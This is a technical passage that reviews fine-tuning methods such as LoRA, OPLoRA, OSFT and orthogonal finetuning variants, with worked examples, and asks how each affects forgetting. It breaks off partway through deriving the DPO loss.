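Two models with the same score on the target task can have quite different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing vectors, while LoRA often added new ones with large singular values, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below some threshold.

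A vector can be nearly perpendicular to every original singular vector, even though those vectors together span the whole space. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them. If LoRA adds a strong enough component along such a mixture, the mixture becomes one of the matrix's main directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in LLaMA-2-7B at ranks up to 256, but none at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics. In RoBERTa, a smaller model, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the rise in loss on pretraining text across learning rates and training times. In LLaMA-2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task.

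Shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix after training tests whether intruders cause forgetting. In a LLaMA-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that part of LoRA's update is harmful and unnecessary for the new task. But the test doesn't fully separate the effect of an intruder's direction from the effect of the update's size, because shrinking an intruder also shrinks the update. Comparing this with shrinking the whole update by the same amount would help separate the two effects.

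In the same experiments, LoRA lost its advantage at a high learning rate, where it forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also did worse when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began. Each task added intruder dimensions, and the models with the lowest-rank adapters, which had the most of them, forgot fastest.

In *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026) found a similar pattern in an image model that learned four tasks in sequence. LoRA lost an average of 14.9 points on earlier tasks, while full fine-tuning lost 7.4. Raising LoRA's rank reduced the forgetting. In a larger version of the model, however, LoRA lost only 2.3 points and full fine-tuning lost 6.9. A low rank can therefore help when a model learns one new domain but hurt when it learns several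 in sequence, though this also depends on the model.

### Training the strong or the weak components

If direction matters, one might choose in advance which directions an adapter can use. Several methods choose them from the singular value decomposition of the base weights:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is the matching output direction and σᵢ is the strength. Each term is a singular component, and the strongest comes first. The matrix from the earlier example, with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), is the sum of two components. The first has strength 10 and rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and the second has strength 5 and rows (0, 0) and (−4, 3).

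*PiSSA* (2024) moves the strongest components of the weight matrix into the adapter, trains them and freezes the rest. It aims to imitate full fine-tuning by changing the most important part of the matrix. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite, starting the adapter from the weakest components and freezing the strong ones, on the theory that the strong ones hold the essential knowledge and the weak ones hold noise or rarely used information. KeepLoRA (2026) also trains in the residual subspace, the directions left over after the main ones.

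In the matrix above, a rank-one PiSSA adapter would start from the component of strength 10, and a rank-one MiLoRA adapter from the component of strength 5. With either adapter, the model initially behaves exactly like the base model, because the frozen part and the adapter add up to W.

Most of the evidence favours leaving the strongest components unchanged. In the sequence of four image tasks, PiSSA forgot more than any other method at both model sizes, losing 20.9 and 23.4 points. *Least but not Last* (2026) moved the adapter's starting point step by step from the strongest components to the weakest. In one of its tests, forgetting fell from 4.55 at the strongest components to 2.67 just below the top 32, and to 2.11 at the weakest. Starting in between gave slightly higher accuracy than starting at either end, and about as little forgetting as starting at the weakest.

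MiLoRA protects the strong directions only at initialisation. The gradient for A on a training input x is Bᵀδxᵀ, so a plain gradient step moves the rows of A along x. If x has a component along v₁, the strongest input direction, the adapter begins to respond to v₁. Freezing the strong components does not prevent this, because the layer adds the adapter's output to theirs. Wang and colleagues considered enforcing a strict separation but chose the looser version because it was simpler and more flexible.

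### OPLoRA's guarantee

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, enforce the separation throughout training. They choose a number k of the strongest components to protect, and collect their output directions as the columns of U_k and their input directions as the columns of V_k. They then define two projections:

P_L = I − U_k U_kᵀ and P_R = I − V_k V_kᵀ

P_R removes the part of an input that lies along the protected input directions, and P_L does the same for outputs. The fine-tuned matrix is

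W′ = W + P_L B A P_R

where A and B can take any values. The singular vectors in V_k are perpendicular and have length one, so V_k V_kᵀ vᵢ = vᵢ for any protected vᵢ. It follows that P_R vᵢ = vᵢ − vᵢ = 0, and

W′vᵢ = Wvᵢ + P_L B A (P_R vᵢ) = σᵢuᵢ

The fine-tuned layer therefore gives exactly the old output for this input, so W′vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. By the same argument, uᵢᵀP_L = 0, which gives uᵢᵀW′ = σᵢvᵢᵀ. The equations for W′vᵢ and uᵢᵀW′ define a singular triple of W′, so training leaves each protected triple unchanged.

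Projecting only the output side would not be enough. In the earlier example, the update with B = (0, 2) and A = (0.6, 0.8) changed the output for the strongest input direction from (10, 0) to (10, 2). P_L leaves this update unchanged because B has no component along the protected output direction, (1, 0). P_R removes the update completely because A lies along the protected input direction.

The calculation adds training time. In Xiong and Xie's experiments, a run took 6 hours 12 minutes, compared with 5 hours 13 minutes for LoRA. They used a fast approximate decomposition, so the protection was not quite exact, but in one measured layer only 0.3% of the update fell within the 128 protected output directions.

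### Whether preserved directions preserve knowledge

OPLoRA changes a layer's output for an input x by P_L B A P_R x, which is guaranteed to be zero only if x lies entirely within the protected directions. Real inputs mix protected and unprotected directions, so the proof does not guarantee that the model keeps the knowledge it shows in responding to them.

For example, suppose we protect the component of strength 10, and training raises the strength of the other from 5 to 25, which OPLoRA permits. The input (0.6, 0.8) still gives (10, 0). But the input (1, 0), a mixture of the two directions, used to give (6, −4) and now gives (6, −20). The protected component is unchanged, but it is no longer the strongest. OPLoRA doesn't limit the size of the update, and in a large matrix the update could still create intruders among the unprotected directions.

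How much this matters depends on how much the protected directions contribute to the layer's output. Xiong and Xie assume that singular values fall off quickly, so that a few directions capture what is essential. Biderman and colleagues found that they fell slowly in the attention matrix they examined in Llama-2-7B, where it took about 2,000 of the 4,096 directions to account for 90% of the variance. Protecting 128 would leave most of that matrix's directions open to change.

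The inputs may be more concentrated. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly inputs from an earlier task lined up with each singular direction in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The three highest values were 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and the rest generally kept declining. This supports protecting the top directions in that layer, but thousands of small components can add up. If 4,000 further directions each measured 0.5, their combined length (the square root of the sum of their squares) would be about 32. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if data from earlier tasks lies mostly in the protected directions.

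If the weak components hold rarely used information, as Wang and colleagues suggest, then methods that train those components risk losing it. A benchmark of common questions might not reveal the loss.

OPLoRA's measured benefits over LoRA are mostly small. After Xiong and Xie trained LLaMA-2-7B on common-sense questions, protecting 128 directions raised scores on three unrelated tests by 0.2 to 0.8 points over LoRA, while protecting 16 gave the same scores as LoRA. After training on mathematics, OPLoRA scored five points higher than LoRA on one science test, but MiLoRA, which does not guarantee this protection, did almost as well. The results omit the base model's scores, so they do not show how much knowledge the model lost with LoRA.

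MiLoRA, however, sometimes failed badly where OPLoRA did not. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, a Qwen model scored 2.6 on a programming test with MiLoRA, 58.6 with LoRA and 59.2 with OPLoRA. All the methods used the same learning rate, so better settings might have prevented MiLoRA's failure.

### Freezing more and training the rest

Nayak and colleagues use a similar protection in Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT), but without a low-rank adapter. They decompose each weight matrix, freeze the components with the largest singular values and train the rest. They also project the gradients so that the trained singular vectors stay perpendicular to the frozen ones. This gives the model far more capacity to learn than LoRA does, with about half of the parameters trainable in one set of experiments.

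OSFT also sets how many components to freeze in each layer. A layer whose outputs point in nearly the same direction as its inputs mostly passes information along. Nayak and colleagues argue that changing such a layer does more damage, so they freeze more of its components. Measuring this similarity requires a small sample of data from the previous task, but they say a fixed schedule that uses no old data also works well.

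Nayak and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on eight varied tasks in a row. OSFT, which freezes the strongest directions, finished with an average accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 23.0% for full fine-tuning. But the OSFT model's score on school mathematics problems, which require it to write out a solution, fell from 26.1 to 7.7, while its scores on MMLU and two common-sense tests rose slightly. The researchers note that other methods also lose mathematical reasoning on this sequence of tasks.

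### Limiting the size of the update

Wi and Park control the size of the update directly with SCLoRA. They write the update in the form of a singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, and train U, V and the strengths in Σ. After each step, they clip any strength above a chosen quantile of the base matrix's singular values, so each matrix gets a limit suited to its scale.

Even with Σ clipped, training could enlarge the update by making the entries of U and V larger. Wi and Park therefore add a penalty that keeps the columns of each matrix close to length one and perpendicular to each other, so SCLoRA's weight constraint depends partly on an objective penalty.

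In the LLaMA-2-7B experiment, clipping reduced the update's spectral norm from 21.46 to 8.70. Perplexity on web text rose to 10.71 rather than 15.26, and the target score was 81.0, versus 77.6 for LoRA. On RoBERTa, LoRA cut accuracy on the model's original word-prediction task from 61.6% to 3.8%, while SCLoRA kept it at 32.0%. A version without the penalty on U and V kept 28.3%, so most of the benefit did not depend on that penalty.

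The size of the update clearly matters, but it doesn't explain everything. In another RoBERTa experiment, on a different task, the LoRA update was more than three times as large as in the first, yet the model kept 32.4% accuracy on the original task. Wi and Park also prove a theorem linking larger updates to a worse fit to the old data, but the theorem scales this effect by the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. In a large network, some combinations of weights hardly affect the outputs, so this eigenvalue is probably close to zero and the theorem guarantees little.

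Another approach is to estimate which changes do harm and penalise those more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds an EWC-like penalty to LoRA, which recovers about four points of performance on the original domain. The method needs stand-in data for the old abilities, and broader data gave better protection.

### Keeping successive tasks apart

O-LoRA protects the directions that earlier fine-tuning used, rather than the strongest directions of the base weights. It trains a new adapter for each task and penalises overlap with the adapters for previous tasks. If two adapters respond to perpendicular input directions, training the second should interfere less with the first.

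O-LoRA's orthogonality penalty seems to help on a sequence of 15 text tasks. Nayak and colleagues report an average final accuracy of 1.6% for a single LoRA adapter trained on every task in turn, 61.2% for a new adapter for each task, and 69.6% for O-LoRA. Most of the improvement came from using separate adapters, and the penalty added about eight points.

In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele (2026) found almost no benefit from O-LoRA on Split-CIFAR100, a set of 100 image classes that a model learns ten at a time. O-LoRA lost 12.9% on earlier tasks, and plain LoRA lost 13.5%. With five runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.73). Steele argues that the tasks were already nearly orthogonal, which left O-LoRA little to improve.

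The measured angles only partly support this. Each is the smallest angle between the directions that two tasks' gradients use, so 90 degrees would mean no overlap. The average was about 60 degrees with plain LoRA, and at that angle a step along one task's closest direction still has half its length along the other's. The average was almost the same with O-LoRA, so O-LoRA barely separated these tasks any further, and the experiment cannot show whether more separation would have reduced forgetting.

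In Steele's formula, forgetting increases as tasks become more separate. This is the opposite of what O-LoRA's design assumes, and it makes the geometric explanation harder to accept. Steele suggests that very different tasks may also be harder to retain. Two simpler changes reduced forgetting more than O-LoRA did on the same images. Adding an EWC penalty to LoRA reduced it to 9.0%, and halving the rank from 8 to 4 reduced it to 8.6%. Neither EWC nor O-LoRA is reliably better, though, since EWC reached only 45.1% accuracy on the 15 text tasks, far below O-LoRA.

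### Orthogonal updates and orthogonal matrices

The word "orthogonal" also describes a quite different kind of constraint. OPLoRA, OSFT and O-LoRA add an update that avoids certain directions. Orthogonal finetuning instead multiplies the whole weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix R (a rotation or reflection):

W′ = WR, with RRᵀ = I

The product WR has the same singular values and output directions as W, but R rotates all the input directions. In the two-by-two example, let R be a quarter turn anticlockwise. The strengths remain 10 and 5, but the input (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (10, 0), now gives (0, 5), and the input (0.8, −0.6) now gives (10, 0). OPLoRA would keep the response to (0.6, 0.8) unchanged but could change the strength of 5 to any other value.

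A rotation therefore does not reserve any input direction for old knowledge. The change it makes to the weights, W(R − I), also need not be low-rank or perpendicular to the strongest directions of W.

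## Orthogonal finetuning as rotation of the weights

Orthogonal finetuning (OFT) rotates all the neurons in a layer together, which keeps the angles between them fixed. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, and suggested that these angles are crucial to how a network represents knowledge. This is the argument that OFT protects what a model already knows, which isn't obvious because a rotation can turn every input direction a layer responds to, including the strongest.

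### Why the angles might matter

Qiu and colleagues developed OFT for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Users fine-tune these models on a few photographs of one subject, such as a pet, or train them to follow an outline or a map of the scene. Too much training can ruin the generated images. The usual precaution was a low learning rate, which keeps the weights near their starting values. Qiu and colleagues doubted that distance between weights shows how well the original model is preserved, and they wanted a measure of how the neurons relate to one another.

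A neuron with weights w responds to an input x with w·x, which equals the lengths of w and x multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct photographs of flowers using these responses. In testing, the network produced almost perfect reconstructions from the cosines alone, but nothing useful from the magnitudes alone.

This experiment tested the angle between a neuron and its input. OFT changes that angle but preserves the angles between neurons, which the experiment did not test. The result supports training a neuron's direction to change what the model draws. It provides little evidence that the angles between neurons store knowledge, which Qiu and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

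In a more relevant experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion to follow control images, with and without the requirement that the neurons turn together. The model trained with this requirement followed the control images accurately after 20 passes through the data, while the one trained without it failed to produce any realistic image.

### Hyperspherical energy and the invariance proof

Qiu and colleagues describe the arrangement of a layer's neurons with a single number, the hyperspherical energy. First scale each neuron wᵢ to length one, ŵᵢ = wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖, which makes it a point on a sphere. The energy is then

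HE(W) = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, summed over all i ≠ j

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. Two neurons that point in nearly the same direction are close together on the sphere and add a large term, so the energy is lowest when the neurons are spread evenly. Earlier researchers training classifiers from scratch tried to keep this energy low because redundant neurons are wasteful. Qiu and colleagues want to keep it at the base model's value during fine-tuning, since spreading the neurons further could destroy the arrangement that pretraining produced. The same invariance motivates RoPO, a method for preference training.

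A penalty on changes in energy would not guarantee that the energy stays the same, but a rotation does. To prove it, write the neurons as the columns of W, so that the layer computes Wᵀx. This is the transpose of the layout used so far, and the update WR becomes RW. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ. After the rotation,

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

because RᵀR = I for any orthogonal matrix. Every dot product is therefore the same as before. The dot product of a neuron with itself is its squared length, so the lengths are unchanged, and so are the angles and the energy. The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so they are unchanged too.

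The input directions do change, as in the earlier two-by-two example. If W = UΣVᵀ, then RW = (RU)ΣVᵀ. R therefore rotates the columns of U, which are the input directions in this layout, and leaves V unchanged.

OFT preserves much more than the energy, which is a single number and could stay the same while individual angles changed. The energy would also stay the same if each neuron were multiplied by its own positive factor, although this would change the neurons' lengths and usually the singular values. Qiu and colleagues tried a variant of OFT that learns such factors along with the rotation and found that it generally worked better.

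### How far a rotation can change behaviour

Two neurons with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length one, and the cosine between them is 0.6. They lie 0.894 apart, so the energy is 2 × 1/0.894 = 2.24. A 30-degree anticlockwise rotation moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.12, 0.99). The cosine is still 0.6 and the energy still 2.24. But for the input (1, 0), the responses change from (1, 0.6) to (0.87, 0.12), so the second neuron barely responds.

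An additive method such as LoRA might instead leave the first neuron unchanged and add (0.5, 0) to the second. The second neuron becomes (1.1, 0.8), which raises the cosine to 0.81 and the energy to 3.23. The responses to (1, 0) become (1, 1.1), a distance of 0.50 from the original responses, the same as under the rotation. For this input, the two updates therefore changed the layer's behaviour equally, although the rotation kept the energy exactly the same and the addition raised it by 45%.

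Preserving the angles therefore doesn't keep the layer's behaviour close to the original. A half turn reverses the sign of every response, to (−1, −0.6), but leaves the energy at 2.24. The constraint does limit the size of the update, whereas LoRA doesn't. For an input of length one, the response can change by at most twice the largest singular value of W, which still allows a complete reversal.

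Another way to see this is to rewrite the fine-tuned layer:

(RW)ᵀx = Wᵀ(Rᵀx)

The finetuned layer behaves exactly like the old one, except that R rotates the input first. The layer can still produce all the old responses, but an input from an older task now produces the response that a different input used to produce. Later layers may or may not be able to use that response.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes almost the opposite view to OFT about what to protect. It cites evidence that large rotations of a language model's leading singular directions are associated with worse performance outside the training domain, and proposes preserving those directions, whereas OFT leaves their input side free to rotate. The reasoning resembles EWC's, with the leading singular directions as a substitute for the full Fisher information that takes less compute.

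Qiu and colleagues also proposed a variant that limits the rotation itself. Constrained orthogonal finetuning (COFT) adds the requirement

‖R − I‖ ≤ ε

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every input as it is. For an input of length one, the response can then change by at most ε times the largest singular value of W. In the two-neuron example, that singular value is 1.26, so ε = 0.1 allows a turn of about 6 degrees and a change in the responses of at most 0.13. This limits the change at each layer for every input, old or new, although small changes can still add up over many layers.

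With a small ε, COFT gave images much like the base model's, and with a large ε it behaved like OFT. Its scores on the new tasks were close to OFT's. For faces drawn to match given landmarks, the average error was 6.92 with COFT and 7.07 with OFT. Qiu and colleagues also found COFT's training more stable.

### Whether orthogonality explains the results

OFT worked well on images. After 2,000 training steps on photographs of a cat, ordinary fine-tuning produced collapsed images. Given a prompt for the cat in a yellow shirt, the LoRA model generated a cat with yellow fur, while the OFT model generated the right cat in a yellow shirt. When the models had to follow a map of the scene, OFT's images overlapped with the map by 27.1%, compared with 23.0% for LoRA.

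In *ETHER*, Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested whether orthogonality explained OFT's performance. They trained a control that multiplied the weights by a matrix with the same block structure and starting point as OFT's, but whose entries could take any value. The control changed the hyperspherical energy, yet performed about as well as OFT. Its overlap on the scene maps was 24.3%, compared with 24.5% for OFT, and its similarity to a given subject was 0.648, compared with 0.652.

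This is hard to reconcile with the failure Qiu and colleagues saw without the constraint. The learning rate may explain some of the difference, since Bini and colleagues found that OFT and the control behaved differently at high learning rates, although the best range was the same for both.

Bini and colleagues think the distance of the multiplying matrix from the identity matters more. Their method, ETHER, uses a single reflection, which is always exactly 2 from the identity, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries. An orthogonal matrix with 4,096 rows can be up to 128 away. ETHER+, a relaxed version of ETHER, stays within 2 but is not orthogonal. It changed the energy more than the control did and had the best overlap on the scene maps, 27.3%.

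So OFT's good results on these image tasks probably don't depend on preserving the angles exactly. But the scores only measure how well the models learned the new task, so orthogonality could still help them retain other abilities.

### Building a rotation from trainable numbers

Training cannot simply adjust the entries of R, because an ordinary gradient step would break the condition RᵀR = I. Qiu and colleagues instead train a skew-symmetric matrix Q, one for which Qᵀ = −Q, and compute R from it with the Cayley transform:

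R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

The transpose of this is Rᵀ = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q), and so

RᵀR = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q)(I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

The two middle factors can swap places, since their product is I − Q² in either order. Each then cancels with its inverse, which leaves I. Any skew-symmetric Q therefore gives an orthogonal matrix, so the optimiser can change Q freely.

In two dimensions, Q has the rows (0, −q) and (q, 0), and R is a rotation by 2 arctan q. For the 30-degree rotation above, q = 0.268. Training starts with Q = 0, so R = I and the model is initially identical to the base model. The Cayley transform gives only rotations, not reflections, but Qiu and colleagues found that this did not hurt performance. The transform also makes COFT easy to implement, because R is approximately I + 2Q for small Q, so limiting the size of Q limits how far R is from the identity.

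A skew-symmetric matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and the entries below the diagonal determine those above it. With b rows, it has b(b − 1)/2 free numbers. For a layer with d = 4,096 inputs, a full rotation would need about 8.4 million, half as many as W itself contains. OFT therefore splits the inputs into d/b groups of b and rotates each group separately, which makes R block-diagonal. The total is

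(d/b) · b(b − 1)/2 = d(b − 1)/2

With blocks of 32, that is 63,488 numbers, about as many as LoRA has at rank 8. *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation* (Yuan, Liu and Xu, 2024) points out that some implementations have stored all b² entries of a block and derived the skew-symmetric matrix from them, which takes roughly twice as many numbers as needed.

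Blocks also restrict which inputs R can mix. The first block can mix inputs 1 to 32 with each other but not with input 33. R therefore preserves the dot products between neurons within each group of inputs as well as across all inputs. These groups depend only on the order of the inputs, not on the model's knowledge. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the block structure introduces a bias and limits flexibility.

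### Mixing inputs across blocks

*Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (2023) lets inputs in different blocks mix by multiplying several sparse orthogonal matrices, each of which groups the inputs differently. The method, known as BOFT, works because a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. With four inputs, for example, the first matrix can rotate inputs 1 and 2 together and inputs 3 and 4 together, and the second can rotate 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Every output then depends on all four inputs. With 4,096 inputs in pairs, 12 such matrices are enough to make every output depend on every input, and they need only 24,576 angles in total.

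A rotation of a single pair of inputs is called a Givens rotation. Its matrix has cos θ twice on the diagonal, sin θ and −sin θ in the matching off-diagonal positions, and the entries of the identity matrix everywhere else. Any rotation in d dimensions is a product of at most d(d − 1)/2 Givens rotations. *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation* (2024) builds its updates from them.

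Yuan and colleagues use reflections instead. A Householder reflection is

H = I − 2uuᵀ

where u is a trainable vector of length one. It reverses the part of an input that lies along u and leaves the rest alone. Their method, Householder reflection adaptation (HRA), multiplies W by a chain of r reflections. A single reflection is never equal to the identity, but two identical ones cancel.

HRA also connects OFT with LoRA. With the neurons as rows again, multiplying out the chain gives

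W′ = W + WUΓUᵀ

where the columns of U are the r vectors, and Γ is a small r by r matrix calculated from them. The change to W therefore has rank at most r, as in LoRA. LoRA trains both of its thin matrices freely, whereas here W and the reflections determine the second one. For a square matrix, HRA needs half as many trainable numbers as LoRA does at the same rank.

The update can change W most when the vectors in U are perpendicular to each other, so Yuan and colleagues add an optional penalty that pushes them towards this. On school mathematics problems, LLaMA-2-7B scored 55.8% with 32 reflections and no penalty, 56.3% with a weak penalty and 52.8% when the vectors had to be exactly perpendicular.

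Nguyen, Choi and Tong (2026), in *LoCO*, apply the low-rank idea to the skew-symmetric matrix itself. They train two thin matrices U and V, each with d rows and r columns, and set

A = UVᵀ − VUᵀ

which is skew-symmetric for any U and V. They then apply the Cayley transform to A. The resulting rotation turns inputs only within a space of at most 2r dimensions, but training can choose that space, whereas OFT's blocks are fixed in advance. A standard identity also reduces the matrix that has to be inverted from d by d to 2r by 2r. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 32 by 32.

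LoCO also lets users adjust the strength of the fine-tuning after training. Multiplying A by a number t before the Cayley transform keeps A skew-symmetric, so R is still a rotation. In two dimensions, setting t = 0.5 halves q and turns the 30-degree rotation into one of about 15 degrees. Setting t = 0 gives the base model, and t = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Nguyen and colleagues found that image quality held up over a wider range of t than when they scaled a LoRA update in the same way. They did not measure how much old ability a smaller t restores, though varying t would be a natural way to test this.

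The table gives the number of trainable values for a matrix with 4,096 inputs, using settings that make the counts roughly equal across methods. LoRA at rank 8 would have 65,536 trainable values for a square matrix.

| Construction | Formula | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | d(d − 1)/2 | 8,386,560 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | d(b − 1)/2 | 63,488 |
| BOFT, 4 factors with blocks of 8 | dm(b − 1)/2 | 57,344 |
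| HRA, 16 reflections | dr | 65,536 |
| LoCO, one rotation with r = 8 | 2dr | 65,536 |

None of these constructions clearly learns best. Yuan and colleagues reported 55.8% for HRA and 50.1% for OFT on the mathematics problems. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar numbers of trainable parameters, HRA scored 50.0%, OFT 49.4%, LoCO 50.2% and BOFT 45.6%. HRA's score differs by 5.8 points between the two papers, more than the 4.6-point gap between the best and worst methods in the second. The computing resources each method needs are a better basis for choosing between them.

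### Rotating the input instead of the weights

OFT originally multiplied R into the weights at every training step and then applied the result to the inputs. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OFTv2, which rotates the input first and then passes it through the frozen weights. The result is the same because (RW)ᵀx = Wᵀ(Rᵀx).

If the software treats R as a dense matrix, multiplying it into a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes about 69 billion multiplications. Rotating the inputs instead, in blocks of 32, takes 131,072 multiplications per token, or about 1.1 billion for a batch of 8,192 tokens. Rotating the inputs also avoids building a second, rotated copy of the weights.

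OFTv2 approximates the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform too. When Q is small enough (a norm below one), the inverse equals an endless sum,

(I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

and OFTv2 keeps only the first few terms. Since Q starts at zero and fine-tuning is usually short, the terms it drops tend to be small.

The OFTv2 paper's abstract gives a speed-up of up to ten times over the original OFT. When measured on Qwen2.5-7B, OFTv2 was about three times as fast and used a third of the memory. The original OFT could not fine-tune anything larger than that model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. OFTv2 needed about as much memory as LoRA and worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

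OFTv2 was still slower than LoRA at full precision. Training Llama-2-7B on mathematics took 15 minutes 10 seconds, compared with 12 minutes 10 seconds for LoRA. OFTv2 was slightly faster on quantised models, whose frozen weights are in a compressed 4-bit format. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 12 hours 28 minutes, compared with 12 hours 52 minutes for LoRA. Rotating the input helps here because the compressed weights can stay unchanged.

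The 2025 paper also argues that a rotated matrix is easier to compress again after training, because rotation preserves the range of the individual weights. Rotation preserves each neuron's length, which limits how large any single weight can become, but it doesn't strictly preserve the range, since it can turn the neuron (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1).

The other constructions vary widely in speed. Nguyen and colleagues timed them on LLaMA-2-7B with about 17 million trainable parameters each. A training step took 151 milliseconds with OFT, which rotated the input first, and 171 to 175 with LoCO. BOFT took 304 to 880 milliseconds, depending on the number of factors. Its sparse matrices require less arithmetic in theory, but GPUs handle their scattered patterns inefficiently, so the software multiplies them into a dense matrix. HRA ran out of memory on a 140-gigabyte GPU.

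### What approximate orthogonality costs

Once OFTv2 cuts the sum short, R is no longer exactly orthogonal and can stretch or shrink its inputs slightly. Adding terms doesn't always reduce this distortion. For the 30-degree rotation, stopping after Q² stretches every input by 0.02%, but stopping after Q³ shrinks it by 0.5%. Stopping after Q² gives the exact rotation times I − Q³. Because Q³ is skew-symmetric, the error is perpendicular to the input and barely affects its length. Stopping after Q³ leaves an error of Q⁴, which acts along the input and changes its length directly.

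Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, found this effect in the OFTv2 software, whose default setting is the less accurate kind. They measured how far a matrix A is from orthogonal by its defect, the spectral norm of AᵀA − I. Over 5,184 trained blocks, the defect ranged from 0.00000013 to 0.014, and even the largest allows a stretch of only about 0.7%. A setting with fewer terms had a smaller defect, but accuracy on six language-understanding tasks differed by at most 0.03 points on average, so errors of this size seem harmless.

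LoCO introduces a different error when it combines several rotations. Instead of applying them one after another, it adds up their separate changes and ignores their interactions. For n rotations that each differ from the identity by at most γ, the defect is at most n(n − 1)γ². With γ = 0.1, that is 0.02 for two rotations and 0.12 for four. In a trained image model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a defect of about 0.1, which would stretch no input by more than about 5%. A single rotation, which they used in their main language experiments, has no such error. Splitting the same number of parameters into two or four rotations made little difference on school mathematics, where they scored 50.3% and 49.5%, compared with 50.2% for one.

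Zhao and colleagues go further and stop constructing a rotation at every step. Their method, RTOFT, replaces R with I + S, where S is skew-symmetric. This is not orthogonal, but its defect is easy to calculate:

(I + S)ᵀ(I + S) = I − S²

The defect is therefore exactly ‖S‖², where ‖S‖ is the spectral norm of S, called the drift. The software checks the drift after each update. If the drift has reached a limit τ, the software replaces I + S with the nearest orthogonal matrix, multiplies that matrix into the weights and resets S to zero. With τ = 0.1, no input stretches by more than 0.5% during training. The software makes the same replacement at the end of training, so the final transform is exactly orthogonal.

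The limit applies only to the drift since the last restoration, so RTOFT, unlike COFT, lets the weights rotate as far as training takes them. In two dimensions, for example, a drift of 0.1 becomes a turn of 5.7 degrees, so a 30-degree rotation would take five restorations and a little more drift.

RTOFT took 3% less time than LoRA to train on the language-understanding tasks, while OFTv2 took 10% more. RTOFT also scored 1.1 points higher than OFTv2 on average. Restoring orthogonality after every step made each step 4.5% to 27.5% slower without measurably improving accuracy. The restoration needs precise arithmetic. In one test with the 16-bit numbers common in training, the error after restoration was 20 times the stated limit.

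Leaving out the restorations did much more damage than the small errors in OFTv2. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and measured its general ability with Huang and colleagues' benchmark. The model lost 2.5 points with one restoration per pass through the data and 13.4 points with none. They also replaced the restorations with a penalty on the size of S. Depending on its strength, the penalty either let the drift exceed the limit or lowered the score on a grammar test by up to 13.9 points.

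Making the transform orthogonal at the end of training recovered only 0.24 points of this loss. The corrected model had exactly the same neuron lengths, angles between neurons, hyperspherical energy and singular values as the base model, but it had still lost about 13 points of general ability. Preserving the angles was therefore not enough to preserve the model's abilities, though keeping the transform close to orthogonal during training evidently helped in this experiment, perhaps because it led training to a less harmful rotation.

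## Rotated weights and modified objectives in preference training

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) already includes an objective penalty, a KL divergence term meant to keep the model near a reference model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. In practice this term is often too weak, and models trained with DPO can give long, repetitive answers and lose some earlier knowledge. Several methods change the loss to prevent this. RoPO instead keeps the loss and constrains the weights so that neurons can only rotate together and change length.

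### How DPO turns preferences into a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning, with β in place of λ as the weight of the penalty. The model that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer y keeps its reference probability, scaled up or down according to its reward r, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

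r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

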